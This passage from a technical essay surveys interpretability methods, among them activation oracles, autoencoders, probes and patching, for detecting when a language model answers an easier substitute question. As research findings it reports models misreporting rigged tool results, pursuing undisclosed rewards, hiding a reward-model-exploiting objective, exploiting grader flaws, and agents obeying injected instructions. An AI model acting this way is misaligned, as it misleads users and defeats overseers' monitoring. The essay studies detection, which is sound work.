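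They then trained a model on facts that its decoder could not have learned, about invented people and their invented foods, sports and countries. The decoder got none of these facts right. When they instead trained only the decoder on the facts, it attributed them to a model that had never been trained on them, with accuracies of 12 to 45 percent. Some of this could be luck, because each question had at most ten possible answers, but a faithful decoder would not have given those answers at all.

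Karvonen and colleagues' oracles did somewhat better on a similar test in which the people were invented but the foods and sports were real. The oracles for open-weight models were right about 14 percent of the time, and the one for Claude 3.5 Haiku was right 35 percent of the time. The untrained version of the open-weight models was right about 5 percent of the time. The prompt contained only the person's name, so the oracles were getting some information from the hidden states, but not much, since the open-weight models could answer more than 80 percent of the questions when asked directly.

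A stricter test keeps the visible words the same and changes only the problem the model is reasoning about. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave Qwen3-32B problems that were either complete or missing a necessary fact. They found 54 neutral fragments, such as "No, because it's a", that could occur in the reasoning about either version, and gave the oracle only the hidden states from those fragments. The oracle classified both versions the same way in 53 of 54 cases. It never identified the missing fact, and it reported missing information 59 percent of the time when the problem was complete.

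Their sycophancy test is closer to the present problem. In it, a user's hint changed the model's answer, but the model's reasoning didn't mention the hint. The oracle was given the hidden states over the whole response and distinguished these cases from ones without a hint with an AUROC of 0.60. That is little better than guessing, though with only ten prompts of each kind, the error range would be roughly 0.35 to 0.85.

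Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, argue that such results understate what oracles can do. On their own sycophancy task, the original oracle was right 50 percent of the time because it nearly always answered "no", yet the difference between its scores for "yes" and "no" had an AUROC of 0.83. The oracle had the same misplaced threshold described in the section on probes. A misplaced threshold cannot explain the earlier figure of 0.60, because that was also an AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. The two tests used different items, and it is not known which result is more typical.

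Bauer and colleagues also improved the training. They trained the oracle on questions about the next part of a model's reasoning, which were meant to be hard to answer from the text so far. With this and other changes, the oracle's score on their set of tests rose from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance, but it still often made things up. One remedy is to sample several answers for each item and keep only the items where most of the answers agree. On a secret-word task, accuracy was 46.6 percent over all items. Requiring at least eight of ten answers to agree kept 19.4 percent of the items, and 94.3 percent of those were right. This filter can remove random inventions, but it will miss a guess that the decoder makes from the prompt every time.

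Training a decoder on the model under suspicion can teach the decoder not to report what it reads. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, trained models to give clues to a secret word without saying it. In one group of these models, an oracle trained on the original model recovered the word 94 percent of the time. The rate fell to 71 percent for oracles trained on models with *other* secret words, and to 35 percent for oracles trained on a model with the same secret word. Probes could still find the word inside the oracle, so the oracle had received the information but learned not to report it.

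A likely reason is that the secret word was present throughout the oracle's training, so it never helped the oracle tell one answer from another. An oracle could miss a habit of going by tone for the same reason. *Activation oracles significantly underperform without a safe...* likewise found that an oracle trained from a model with a planted quirk rarely identified the quirk. The paper adds that a clean earlier version of the model may not exist, because some behaviours develop gradually. If one exists, the investigator should train the decoder on it.

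For the unemployment stories, the investigator should give an ordinary model the passage, the question and the answer, and ask it the same thing as the decoder. If it also replies "the gloomy mood", the decoder has added nothing. The investigator should also run the decoder on states from neutral passages with the same figures, and on states from a model that demonstrably uses the trend. In the second case, the decoder's explanation should change even though the passage is the same.

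### Descriptions without a question

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, at Anthropic, dispensed with the question. In their *natural language autoencoder*, one copy of the model turns a hidden state into a few paragraphs of text, and another turns the text back into a hidden state. Training rewards the pair for ending up close to the original:

variance explained = 1 − (mean squared error) / (mean squared distance from the average hidden state)

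The trained versions reached 0.6 to 0.8. The investigator asks no specific question, so the description cannot be influenced by one, but it can still repeat the prompt and often contains invented details. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific claims, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens more often than those that appeared once. Someone looking for candidate substitute questions should therefore read the descriptions at many tokens and for many wrong answers, and take seriously only the claims that recur.

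In one of Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, a user asked the model to do a sum with a code tool. The correct result was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 and didn't mention the discrepancy, although it had instructions to report results accurately. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then gone back to it. An attribution graph supported this. Features for a number ending in 91 were active while the model read the problem, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. If the user wanted the tool's result, the model answered "what is the sum?" instead, without saying so.

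In another case, the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one and never mentioned the reward. The descriptions of its hidden states did mention the reward, which suggests the substitute question "which number will score well?" Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, converted both versions back into hidden states, and added the difference at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. Adding a random vector had less effect. New conflict items could reward multiples of three or numbers above fifty, to test whether the answers follow the reward.

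### Models trained to explain themselves

A related approach is to train a model to predict the results of experiments on itself. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models to describe what activates a feature, to predict how the output changes when a hidden state is patched, and to predict whether the answer to a multiple-choice question would change if a hint were removed. For each task, they got the correct explanations by running the experiment or using an existing method of labelling features.

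A model generally explained itself better than another model explained it, even when the other model was larger. A model trained to describe its own features needed 0.8 percent of the training data to match a baseline that reused the description of the most similar known feature. On the hint task, Qwen was the better explainer overall, but each model still had some advantage in explaining itself.

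To look for an unnamed cue, the investigator could ask such a model, for each sentence in a passage, whether the answer would change without it. The sentences it picks out might share a gloomy tone. For short passages, however, deleting each sentence and checking the answer is simpler. The predictions would save more work in patching, where a full search over layers and positions takes a lot of compute. But they could miss kinds of cue that were absent from the training experiments, such as tone if the model was trained only on the effects of removing hints. Tone is spread over many sentences and survives the loss of any one of them.

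### Can investigators find what they do not suspect?

An explanation that looks convincing to someone who knows the answer may be useless to someone who doesn't. *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo et al., 2022) tested three kinds of explanation on image classifiers with planted shortcuts: maps of the important parts of an image, scores for human concepts, and lists of the most influential training images. None was reliable when the user did not know which shortcut to look for, especially if the shortcut was hard to see, such as a slight blur in the background. The maps also sometimes indicated a shortcut in classifiers that did not use one. Tone is more like the blur than like an actor's name, because it has no single location.

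*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes a comparable test on a language model. Anthropic trained the model to do whatever it believed *reward models*, the systems that score answers during training, would rate highly. The model had learned about these supposed preferences, such as one for chocolate in recipes, from invented research documents, and it concealed that it was acting on them. When a user asks such a model for a good recipe, it answers a question closer to "what recipe would score well?" Four teams investigated the model without knowing what was wrong with it. Three found the objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary conversation. The fourth team, which could only converse with the model, did not find it.

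Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the exercise in 2026 with AI agents as the investigators. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6 because it did not know of the earlier study. The target was a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku trained to act on 47 of the 52 invented preferences. The researchers trained a natural language autoencoder and a sparse autoencoder on general text that did not include the invented documents. An agent succeeded if it established that the target knew it was exploiting documented biases in reward models.

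Agents with the natural language autoencoder could succeed without access to the training data. Typically, an agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read the autoencoder's descriptions along the response, and found phrases such as "known reward model biases". The sparse autoencoder did not reliably help. It had features for individual shortcuts, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for the substitute question behind them, which only the natural language autoencoder revealed.

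The natural language autoencoder did not significantly increase the number of odd habits the agents found, so it helped them more with explaining behaviour than with noticing it. Descriptions from an autoencoder trained on a later layer mentioned individual preferences but not reward models. When agents could search the model's initial training documents, they found the invented research almost at once with a plain text search, and the autoencoder added nothing.

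It worked here even though the researchers built it from the altered model itself, an arrangement that prevented activation oracles from detecting a secret word in another study. The two studies differ in too many ways to tell why their results differed.

The agents also knew that something was wrong, because their instructions were to find the cause of the model's misalignment. Their success rate therefore doesn't measure how often they would have reported a hidden objective in an ordinary model. That rate matters to someone who has a list of wrong answers but no candidate substitute question, since many such lists will have a more mundane explanation, such as hard passages or a preference for "no".

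## Judging whether a detection has succeeded

The claim that a model answered a different question can mean several things, which need different evidence. A correlation between the model's errors and the tone of the passage supports the claim, but the case is stronger if changing the model's internal representation of tone also changes its answer. Neither result shows that a probe would catch the same fault in news articles published later.

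### Six claims and their evidence

The table lists the claims roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | A result that would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| **The answers follow the substitute question** | Conflict items, with the substitute question's answers written down beforehand | The errors don't change when the tone does |
| **The substitute quantity is readable inside the model** | A probe that works on new stories | A classifier that sees only the text does as well |
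| **That quantity drives the answer** | Swapping it changes the answer | An irrelevant swap changes the answer as much |
| **The posed quantity does not drive the answer** | Swapping it barely changes the answer | The same swap also fails in neutral passages |
| **The detector works on new material** | Tests on subjects and templates absent from its training | Its score falls to chance on them |
| **The detector beats cheaper signals** | A comparison on the same items | The model's own uncertainty does as well |

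An investigator who claims that a model has substituted an easier question must show that its answer depends on the tone of the passages and not on the trend, and rewriting the passages can be enough to show this. Claims that a detector works on new material and outperforms signals that are easier to obtain are about the detector rather than the model. Both can be true of a detector that doesn't detect substitution at all, such as one that picks out hard questions.

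Evidence for one claim often does not support the next. For example, *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) describes a pattern in synthetic training data that a classifier could detect but that made no measurable difference to how much a model relied on the shortcut.

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested whether models that had been told an expert's answer to a question used it again when they explained their own answers. The models answered multiple-choice questions after reading that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option, which made three models choose that option 64 to 68 percentage points more often. In one model, a direction in the hidden states encoded the expert's choice very accurately (R² of 0.95, where 1 is perfect), and editing the states along it had a clearly larger effect than editing them along a comparable random direction. However, editing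 along a direction fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61 to 76 percent of the same effect, so most of the effect did not depend on which option the expert had chosen.

The same control would work for tone. If swapping along the tone direction changes the logit difference Δ by 2.4, and swapping along a direction fitted to shuffled tone labels changes it by 1.6, only the remaining 0.8 is evidence about tone. The investigator should also check that the two swaps changed the hidden states by similar amounts. Eftekharizadeh concludes from a failed control only that the claim is "not established", since the model might use the information through a route the experiment did not test.

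Successful interventions are limited in what they show, too. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model refusing harmful requests. If changing a hidden state makes the model refuse, that state affects refusal under the conditions tested. The experiment does not show that the state is the only mechanism behind refusal, or that changing it would work against a new kind of attack.

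### From results to a diagnosis

The next table combines the behavioural, probing and patching results for the unemployment stories. The trend probe's score is for conflict items that the model answers wrongly.

| Diagnosis | Answers on conflict items | Trend probe | Tone swap | Trend swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Trend worked out but unused** | Follow the tone, wherever the threshold is | Well above chance | Changes Δ | Barely changes Δ, though the probe's reading reverses |
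| **Trend never worked out** | Follow the tone, wherever the threshold is | Near chance at every layer and position | Changes Δ | Barely changes Δ |
| **Misplaced threshold** | Wrong answers are nearly all the same word, and moving the threshold corrects most of them | Well above chance | Changes Δ less than the trend swap does | Changes Δ, but often not the answer |
| **No substitution** | Mostly right, or wrong in ways unrelated to tone | Above chance if the model knows the trend | Barely changes Δ | Changes Δ if the model knows the trend |

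A probe can miss a trend that the model has worked out, so the investigator should also run it on neutral passages about which the model answers correctly. If the probe detects the trend in the neutral passages but not in the gloomy ones, the model has probably failed to make the comparison in the gloomy ones. If the probe detects it in neither, the probe is faulty.

Some results will not fit any row. A model may combine tone and trend, or it may rely on tone and also have a misplaced threshold. Reporting those results as they stand is better than forcing them into the nearest diagnosis.

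### A physics test with certified answers

*Confidence Without Cause* (Mishra, Sharma and Kumar, 2026) addresses several of these claims using physics problems, with unusually thorough controls. Its benchmark, DECOY, consists of 155 families of problems. Each family contains four versions of one problem that differ only in a detail that cannot affect the answer. For example, one problem gives an object's mass and speed and asks for its kinetic energy, but also mentions the area of the laboratory floor, which is 10, 20, 40 or 80 square metres depending on the version.

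For most families, a computer algebra program solved the governing equation and confirmed that the detail did not appear in the solution. When the detail was a change of units, the program checked that the conversion was exact. These checks give a stronger guarantee than a panel of readers could give about a change of tone. Mishra and colleagues have not yet had physicists check whether the details also seem irrelevant to a reader.

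They measured the log-probability that a model gave to the correct answer in each version. If *p*₀ is the probability in the base version and *p*₁, *p*₂ and *p*₃ are the probabilities in the others, the family's score is

*S* = the largest of (log *p*₀ − log *p*ⱼ), for *j* = 1, 2, 3

A family counted as *sensitive* if *S* was at least 0.5 nats, the unit of natural logarithms. A fall of 0.5 nats divides a probability by about 1.65. The threshold was set using a pilot of 30 families, before any probe was trained.

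Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was sensitive on 70 of the 140 families in the main test (50.0 percent), and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was sensitive on 32 (22.9 percent). Both models were sensitive on 25 families, compared with the 16 expected if the two sets were unrelated, so some problems seem to trigger the effect in either model. The table shows Qwen's results by type of detail.

| Detail that changes | Example | Families | Sensitive |
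|---|---|---|---|
| **An irrelevant variable** | The temperature of a wall | 35 | 34.3% |
| **A distractor in the answer's units** | The torque of a separate wrench | 100 | 53.0% |
| **The units of the given quantity** | 200 W or 0.2 kW | 5 | 100% |

### Confidence can shift without a substitution

Qwen answered the kinetic energy question correctly in all four versions. The family still counts as sensitive because the log-probability of the correct answer fell by 1.03 nats between the smallest floor area and the largest. The floor area evidently influenced the model, but it still answered the question it was asked.

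A torque problem shows more clearly what a substitution would require. A force of 20 newtons acts at 60 degrees on a lever 0.4 metres long, and a separate wrench produces its own torque. The correct answer is 6.928 newton-metres.

| The other wrench's torque | Qwen's answer | Llama's answer |
|---|---|---|
| **3.5** | 13.86 | 8 |
| **6.9** | 6.84 | 8 |
| **10.0** | 8.0 | 8 |
| **14.0** | 8.0 | 8.0 |

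A model that reported the wrong wrench's torque would have answered 3.5, 6.9, 10.0 and 14.0. Llama's answer never changed, and only one of Qwen's four answers was close to the corresponding value. Yet the family is sensitive for both models, with drops of 10.03 nats for Qwen and 2.00 nats for Llama.

These drops are large, but the probabilities were tiny to begin with. Qwen gave the correct answer a log-probability of about −45.5 in the base version, or roughly 2 chances in 10²⁰. Formatting may be part of the reason, since the test scored "N\*m" and the models write "N.m". Qwen was never going to give that answer, so a further drop is weak evidence of which question it was answering.

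The repeated answer of 8 is more suggestive. It is 0.4 × 20, the torque if the force acted at a right angle to the lever. Both models may have answered that easier question, which doesn't involve the other wrench. One problem cannot establish this, but changing the angle to 30 degrees would be an easy test. The correct answer would become 4, and a model that ignores the angle would still output 8.

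The label also has no baseline for harmless changes. Suppose that any small edit, such as renaming the object, moves the log-probability up or down at random, with a standard deviation of σ. The lowest of three such values is on average 0.85σ below the mean, so the average *S* would be 0.85σ even if the model treated the irrelevant detail like any other text. With σ = 0.6, the average would be 0.51 nats, close to the 0.515 found for the irrelevant-variable families. DECOY would need to measure the effect of other harmless edits to rule this out.

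When a question asks for a unit change, such as giving a power as 0.2 kW and asking for it in watts, Qwen's probability is split between the converted figure and the one displayed. Repeating the displayed figure could be a substitution, but a fall in the probability of "200 W" does not show that a substitution happened.

Mishra and colleagues say that their score describes the model's output, and that whether the model used the detail as a step in its reasoning is a separate question. To test for substitution, they would need to predict the answer that each detail would produce, and vary the relevant quantities, such as mass and speed, to see whether the answers still depended on them.

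### Comparing a probe with cheaper signals

The DECOY probe predicts whether a family is sensitive from Qwen's hidden states at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the four versions. Mishra and colleagues tested it on 135 families, each time training on 134 and predicting the one left out. Its best AUROC was 0.760, at layer 18 of 28. They did not adjust the confidence interval (0.675 to 0.838) for having picked the best layer.

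| Predictor of sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|
| **Hidden-state probe trained on correctness** | 0.766 |
| **Hidden-state probe trained on sensitivity** | 0.760 |
| **Entropy of the model's output** | 0.727 |
| **Comparing the model's outputs on two versions** | 0.668 |
| **Words in the prompt** | 0.651 |
| **Words in the written reasoning** | 0.599 |
| **Another language model as judge** | 0.480 |

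*Entropy* measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. It comes from the same run of the model as the hidden states, but computing it doesn't require access to them.

To compare the probe with entropy, the researchers used a *paired bootstrap*. They drew 135 families at random, with replacement, and recorded the difference between the two predictors' scores on that sample. They repeated this 10,000 times. An unusually easy sample raises both scores, so pairing removes much of the variation that two separate intervals would include. The probe's advantage was 0.033, with a 95 percent interval from −0.074 to 0.141, so the probe could be better than entropy, equal to it or somewhat worse. The interval's width shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so establishing an advantage of 0.033 would take about 1,400 families, roughly ten times as many.

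If the probe had been compared only with the words in the prompt, it would have shown an advantage of 0.11 and looked much more valuable. Mishra and colleagues recommend the paired comparison with a trained entropy baseline as standard practice, which seems right. Adding hidden states to a combination of nine measurements that are easier to obtain raised the AUROC from 0.705 to 0.772, but the gain's interval also just included zero (−0.001 to 0.137).

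The correctness probe raises a more serious doubt about what the sensitivity probe detects. It was trained to predict whether Qwen would answer correctly, yet it predicted sensitivity slightly better than the sensitivity probe did. Perhaps both mostly detect hard problems. When the researchers removed the part of the sensitivity probe's score that the correctness score could explain, the remainder still predicted sensitivity with an AUROC of 0.738. This suggests that difficulty isn't the whole explanation, but if the correctness score is a noisy measure of difficulty, the remainder will still partly reflect difficulty.

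Other studies have also found that monitors only slightly outperform signals that take little compute. In *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?*, Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) trained monitors to predict whether a user's hint had changed a model's answer to a moral question. Monitors that read the original run scored 0.96 to 0.98 in four models. The difference between the logits of the two possible answers alone scored 0.92 to 0.96, probably because the hint is more likely to have changed the answer when the suggested answer's logit is only slightly higher.

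As controls, other monitors were trained on states from a fresh run of the same model, with the conversation reworded or presented in another format. Monitors with access to the original states outperformed the strongest of these controls by at most 0.014. The advantage was sometimes larger on items where rewording the question changed the model's behaviour. A second run is a poor guide to the first on those items, so they are the ones to use when testing whether a detector relies on information specific to the original computation.

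In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) tried to predict wrong answers to 500 trivia questions. The model's confidence in its output predicted errors better than a probe did in all five models with at least 410 million parameters, by 0.101 for Pythia-6.9B and 0.081 for Qwen2.5-7B. Pushing hidden states along the probe's direction corrected no wrong answers in any of the seven models. Roy and colleagues argue that probes still have the advantage of working before the model has written anything. This advantage largely disappears for a one-word answer, because the logits for "yes" and "no" are available at the same time as the final hidden state.

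For models that reason at length, how early they settle on an answer can help detect a shortcut, and it takes little compute to measure. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, counted an answer as a shortcut if it was correct with a hint in the prompt and wrong without it. In other tests, the shortcut exploited a flaw in the program that marked the answers, and they checked whether the answer still passed after they fixed the flaw. Entropy measured throughout the reasoning detected these shortcuts with AUROCs from 0.64 to 0.90, depending on the task and the kind of shortcut. A probe for tone in a reasoning model should also have to outperform this entropy measure.

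### New problems, new domains

A probe tested on the kinds of problem it was trained on may have learned to recognise those kinds. In DECOY, 71 percent of the families share a template with others, so when one family is left out, another with the same template often remains in the training set. The probe's most confident errors fit this explanation, because it gave high scores to problems that resembled sensitive ones but whose distractor was far from the correct answer.

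When Mishra and colleagues held out whole areas of physics, the probe's AUROC was 0.750. With shuffled labels it averaged 0.734, so the difference could easily be chance (*p* = 0.368), and they conclude that they have not shown the probe to work in new domains. But a probe trained on shuffled sensitivity labels should score about 0.5. A score of 0.734 suggests either a flaw in the test or that the shuffling affected something else, such as which problems belonged to which area, and the paper does not establish which. If the shuffling changed which problems belonged to which area, the result would be more encouraging, because it would mean that new areas were no harder for the probe than random groups of problems.

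The researchers also tested a frozen probe on fifteen families built after its training. It scored 0.820 across all fifteen, but only 0.667 within the group of five families that had distractors in the answer's units and 0.688 within the group of ten that had changes of units.

The gap arises because the AUROC includes pairs of families from different groups. The ten sensitive families and five stable ones make 50 pairs, of which the probe ranked 41 correctly. In 28 of the pairs the two families came from different groups, and the probe ranked 26 of those correctly. But eight of the ten unit-change families were sensitive, compared with two of the five others. A detector that scored every unit-change family above every other family, and ranked families within each group at chance, would have an AUROC of 0.70. An investigator testing a tone detector on both news stories and company reports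 should therefore report the AUROC for each kind of text as well as the overall figure.

Probes trained on one kind of irrelevant detail did no better than chance when tested on another. The AUROC was 0.451 for probes trained on irrelevant variables and tested on distractors in the answer's units, and 0.511 when the training and test sets were swapped.

### Switching off attention heads

To look for a cause, Mishra and colleagues switched off four attention heads in layer 16 of Qwen on 20 strongly sensitive families with distractors in the answer's units. They measured recovery as the change in *S* divided by its original value, so 1 means the drop has gone. This resembles the recovery formula for patching, but it applies to the difference between versions of a problem. Recovery averaged 1.870, and head 11 accounted for nearly all of it.

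One of the six controls checked for general damage. Accuracy on 40 other families hardly changed, rising from 0.700 to 0.713. The table shows the other five controls.

| Intervention | Average recovery | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| **Switching off the four heads** | 1.870 | The main result |
| **Random changes of the same size** | 0.021 | Whether any disturbance would do |
| **The same knockout at another layer** | 0.374 | Whether the layer matters |
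| **States from an unrelated family** | −0.037 | Whether any foreign state would do |
| **States from a family with the same answer** | 0.405 | Whether the effect depends on the answer |
| **States from a stable family with a similar detail** | 0.590 | Whether any such detail would do |

The controls are good evidence that these heads affect the probability of the correct answer in Qwen. But the states from stable families produced about a third of the effect, so the heads' influence is not entirely specific to sensitivity.

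A recovery of 1.870 is also too large. If *S* was originally 2 nats, it would become 2 × (1 − 1.87) = −1.74, meaning the correct answer would be at least 1.74 nats more likely in every altered version than in the base version. The detail would still change the model's confidence, but in the opposite direction, and the family would count as stable because the label is based only on falls. Capping each family's recovery at 1 gives an average of 0.969, but that treats every reversal as a complete success. It would be better to measure how far apart the four log-probabilities remain after the knockout.

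The effect carried over to five families with irrelevant variables, but mostly did not carry over to five with changes of units. In Llama, the average recovery was 1.748, with an interval from −3.461 to 6.653, which is too wide to show whether the effect was present. A 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model showed almost no effect.

On the six claims, DECOY provides causal evidence from one model that certain heads carry a detail's influence on confidence. It provides no evidence that the answers follow a substitute question or that the relevant quantities have stopped mattering. It also does not show that its detector works in new domains or beats entropy.

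### How many flags would be right?

AUROC does not measure how a detector performs at the specific threshold someone will use. With the threshold set to flag 10 percent of stable families, the DECOY probe caught 20 of the 70 sensitive families (missing 71.4 percent) and entropy caught 25 (missing 64.3 percent). Entropy, which takes less compute, therefore did slightly better here despite its lower AUROC.

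The usefulness of a flag also depends on how common the problem is. If a share π of questions are affected, and the detector flags a share *t* of those and a share *f* of the rest, then

share of flags that are right = π*t* / (π*t* + (1 − π)*f*)

For the probe, *t* is 0.286 and *f* is 0.10. The table works this out for 1,000 questions.

| | 5% affected | 50% affected |
|---|---|---|
| **Affected questions** | 50 | 500 |
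| **Affected and flagged** | 14.3 | 143 |
| **Unaffected but flagged** | 95 | 50 |
| **Share of flags that are right** | 13% | 74% |

Half of DECOY's families were sensitive for Qwen, partly because the researchers wrote problems to provoke the effect. Ordinary questions probably provoke it less often, though nobody knows how often. If 5 percent of them did, about seven flags in eight would be false alarms. A question without a flag would still have a 4.0 percent chance of being affected, compared with 5 percent for all questions, so a missing flag would be little reassurance. Entropy would do only slightly better, with 16 percent of its flags correct.

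The false-alarm rate may also be higher in use than intended. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, studied a monitor that predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in its data. The monitor had an AUROC of 0.922, but at a threshold chosen for a 5 percent false-alarm rate, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed. In tests of two related monitors, thresholds chosen for a 10 percent false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7 and 20.0 percent.

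One reason is that a threshold depends on the few highest-scoring unaffected items. Suppose an investigator sets it at the highest score among *n* independent unaffected items. The true false-alarm rate will exceed 5 percent only if all *n* scores fall below the top 5 percent of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95ⁿ. This probability drops below 5 percent when *n* reaches 59, so the investigator needs at least 59 items to be 95 percent sure that the false-alarm rate is no more than 5 percent. By the same reasoning, with DECOY's 65 stable families, an investigator could be 95 percent sure of a rate no higher than 10 percent only if the threshold flagged at most two of them. The figures above come from a looser threshold, and a stricter one would miss at least as many sensitive families.

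False alarms also accumulate across questions. If each of ten questions about a report has an independent 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 percent. An investigator should therefore state whether a false-alarm rate applies to a question, a document or a whole conversation.

### Planted and natural substitutions

To calculate a miss rate, the investigator has to know which answers were substitutions. One way to know this is to train the model to make substitutions, as in the film-review study.

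In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) did this on a large scale. They trained 720 copies of a small model to make decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten listed facts. Some models also learned to explain their rule honestly, some to give a false explanation, and some to give none. An automated investigator saw ten of a model's decisions, sometimes with the output of an interpretability tool, and had to predict the model's other decisions.

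When the models gave no explanation, the investigator correctly predicted 75.0 percent of decisions from the examples alone and 79.7 percent with the best tool, which used gradients to estimate how much each fact affected the decision. Tools that read the contents of hidden states added almost nothing. Their output mostly reflected which fact a field described rather than whether the rule used that fact. When the explanations were honest, reading them gave 81.8 percent accuracy, compared with 79.4 percent for the best internal tool. Without this comparison, an evaluation could have credited the internal tools with information that was available by asking the models.

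Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that simple planted rules are less realistic, but argue that a method that fails in these favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed in harder ones. Success in these conditions, however, does not show that a method will work in harder ones, because a tone detector that finds a planted habit may depend on side effects of the training that planted it.

Training that plants a habit in a model can also damage the model's other abilities, and this damage can apparently make the habit either harder or easier to find. *How to train your model organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) reports tests on 19 models with harmless planted quirks. A tool that reads likely words from hidden states recovered the quirk more often from models that had kept more of their general knowledge (a rank correlation of 0.76). The paper also describes planting demographic biases in a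 model answering medical questions, such as a tendency to diagnose rheumatoid arthritis in women. A similar tool revealed more of a racial bias in models that had kept more of their medical accuracy, but less of the gender bias in models that had kept more of their conversational ability.

Their checks would suit a planted tone habit. They would test whether the model says "no" to gloomy passages much more often than to matched neutral ones, and whether it has kept its general knowledge and its ability to hold a conversation. They would also test whether a judge can tell its written reasoning from the original model's, and whether the subject of its training can be detected in its hidden states on unrelated text. In their experiments, training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers did less damage than training on example answers, and moving the weights part of the way back towards the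 original model helped further.

Natural cases avoid these side effects, but someone has to label them. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers lack trustworthy labelled examples of strategic deception, because a label requires knowing what a model believes and intends. Training a model to deceive does not solve this, because the trained behaviour may be closer to a reflex than a plan. Substitution in the modest sense is easier to label because it does not involve intent. An investigator can rewrite the tone and the trend of each story separately and see which one the answer follows. These labels are less certain than those for planted cases, especially when answers are close to the threshold, but they describe a model that people use.

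The two kinds of evidence work best in sequence. The investigator could first train one copy of a model to answer from tone and another, on the same passages, to answer correctly. Only if a detector can tell these copies apart should the investigator test it, with its threshold unchanged, on natural conflict items from the unmodified model, labelled by rewriting. If the detector succeeds only on the planted cases, it has probably learned to recognise the effects of the training.

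### What to report

*Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) audits ten interpretability papers and argues that researchers should state the assumptions behind their causal claims. For a substitution, one such assumption is that swapping the tone changes nothing else that matters to the answer. A report should also include:

- the posed question, the substitute question and the date on which the investigator wrote the substitute down
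- the exact model and prompt, and how the investigator chose the layers, positions and thresholds
- accuracy on congruent and conflict items, and whether the wrong *answers*, not just the model's confidence, follow the substitute question
- the effects of swapping each quantity, with margins of error and every control, including those that failed or produced no data
- results on new subjects and templates, given separately for each kind of item
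- a paired comparison with the logit difference, entropy and a classifier that sees only the text
- misses and false alarms at a fixed threshold, the number of independent items behind them, and the share of flags that would be right at a realistic rate of substitution
- whether the cases were planted or natural, and how the investigator labelled them

The main finding for the constructed unemployment example, whose results are hypothetical, might be written as: "On 200 conflict items the model was wrong 78 times, and its errors followed the passage's tone. A probe recovered the correct trend in 70 of those cases. Swapping the tone changed the logit difference by 2.4. Swapping the trend changed it by −0.1 (95 percent interval −0.4 to 0.2), compared with −2.8 in neutral passages. We conclude that in gloomy stories of this kind the model works out the trend but answers from the tone. We have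 not tested other subjects, or whether a probe would detect this better than the model's uncertainty."
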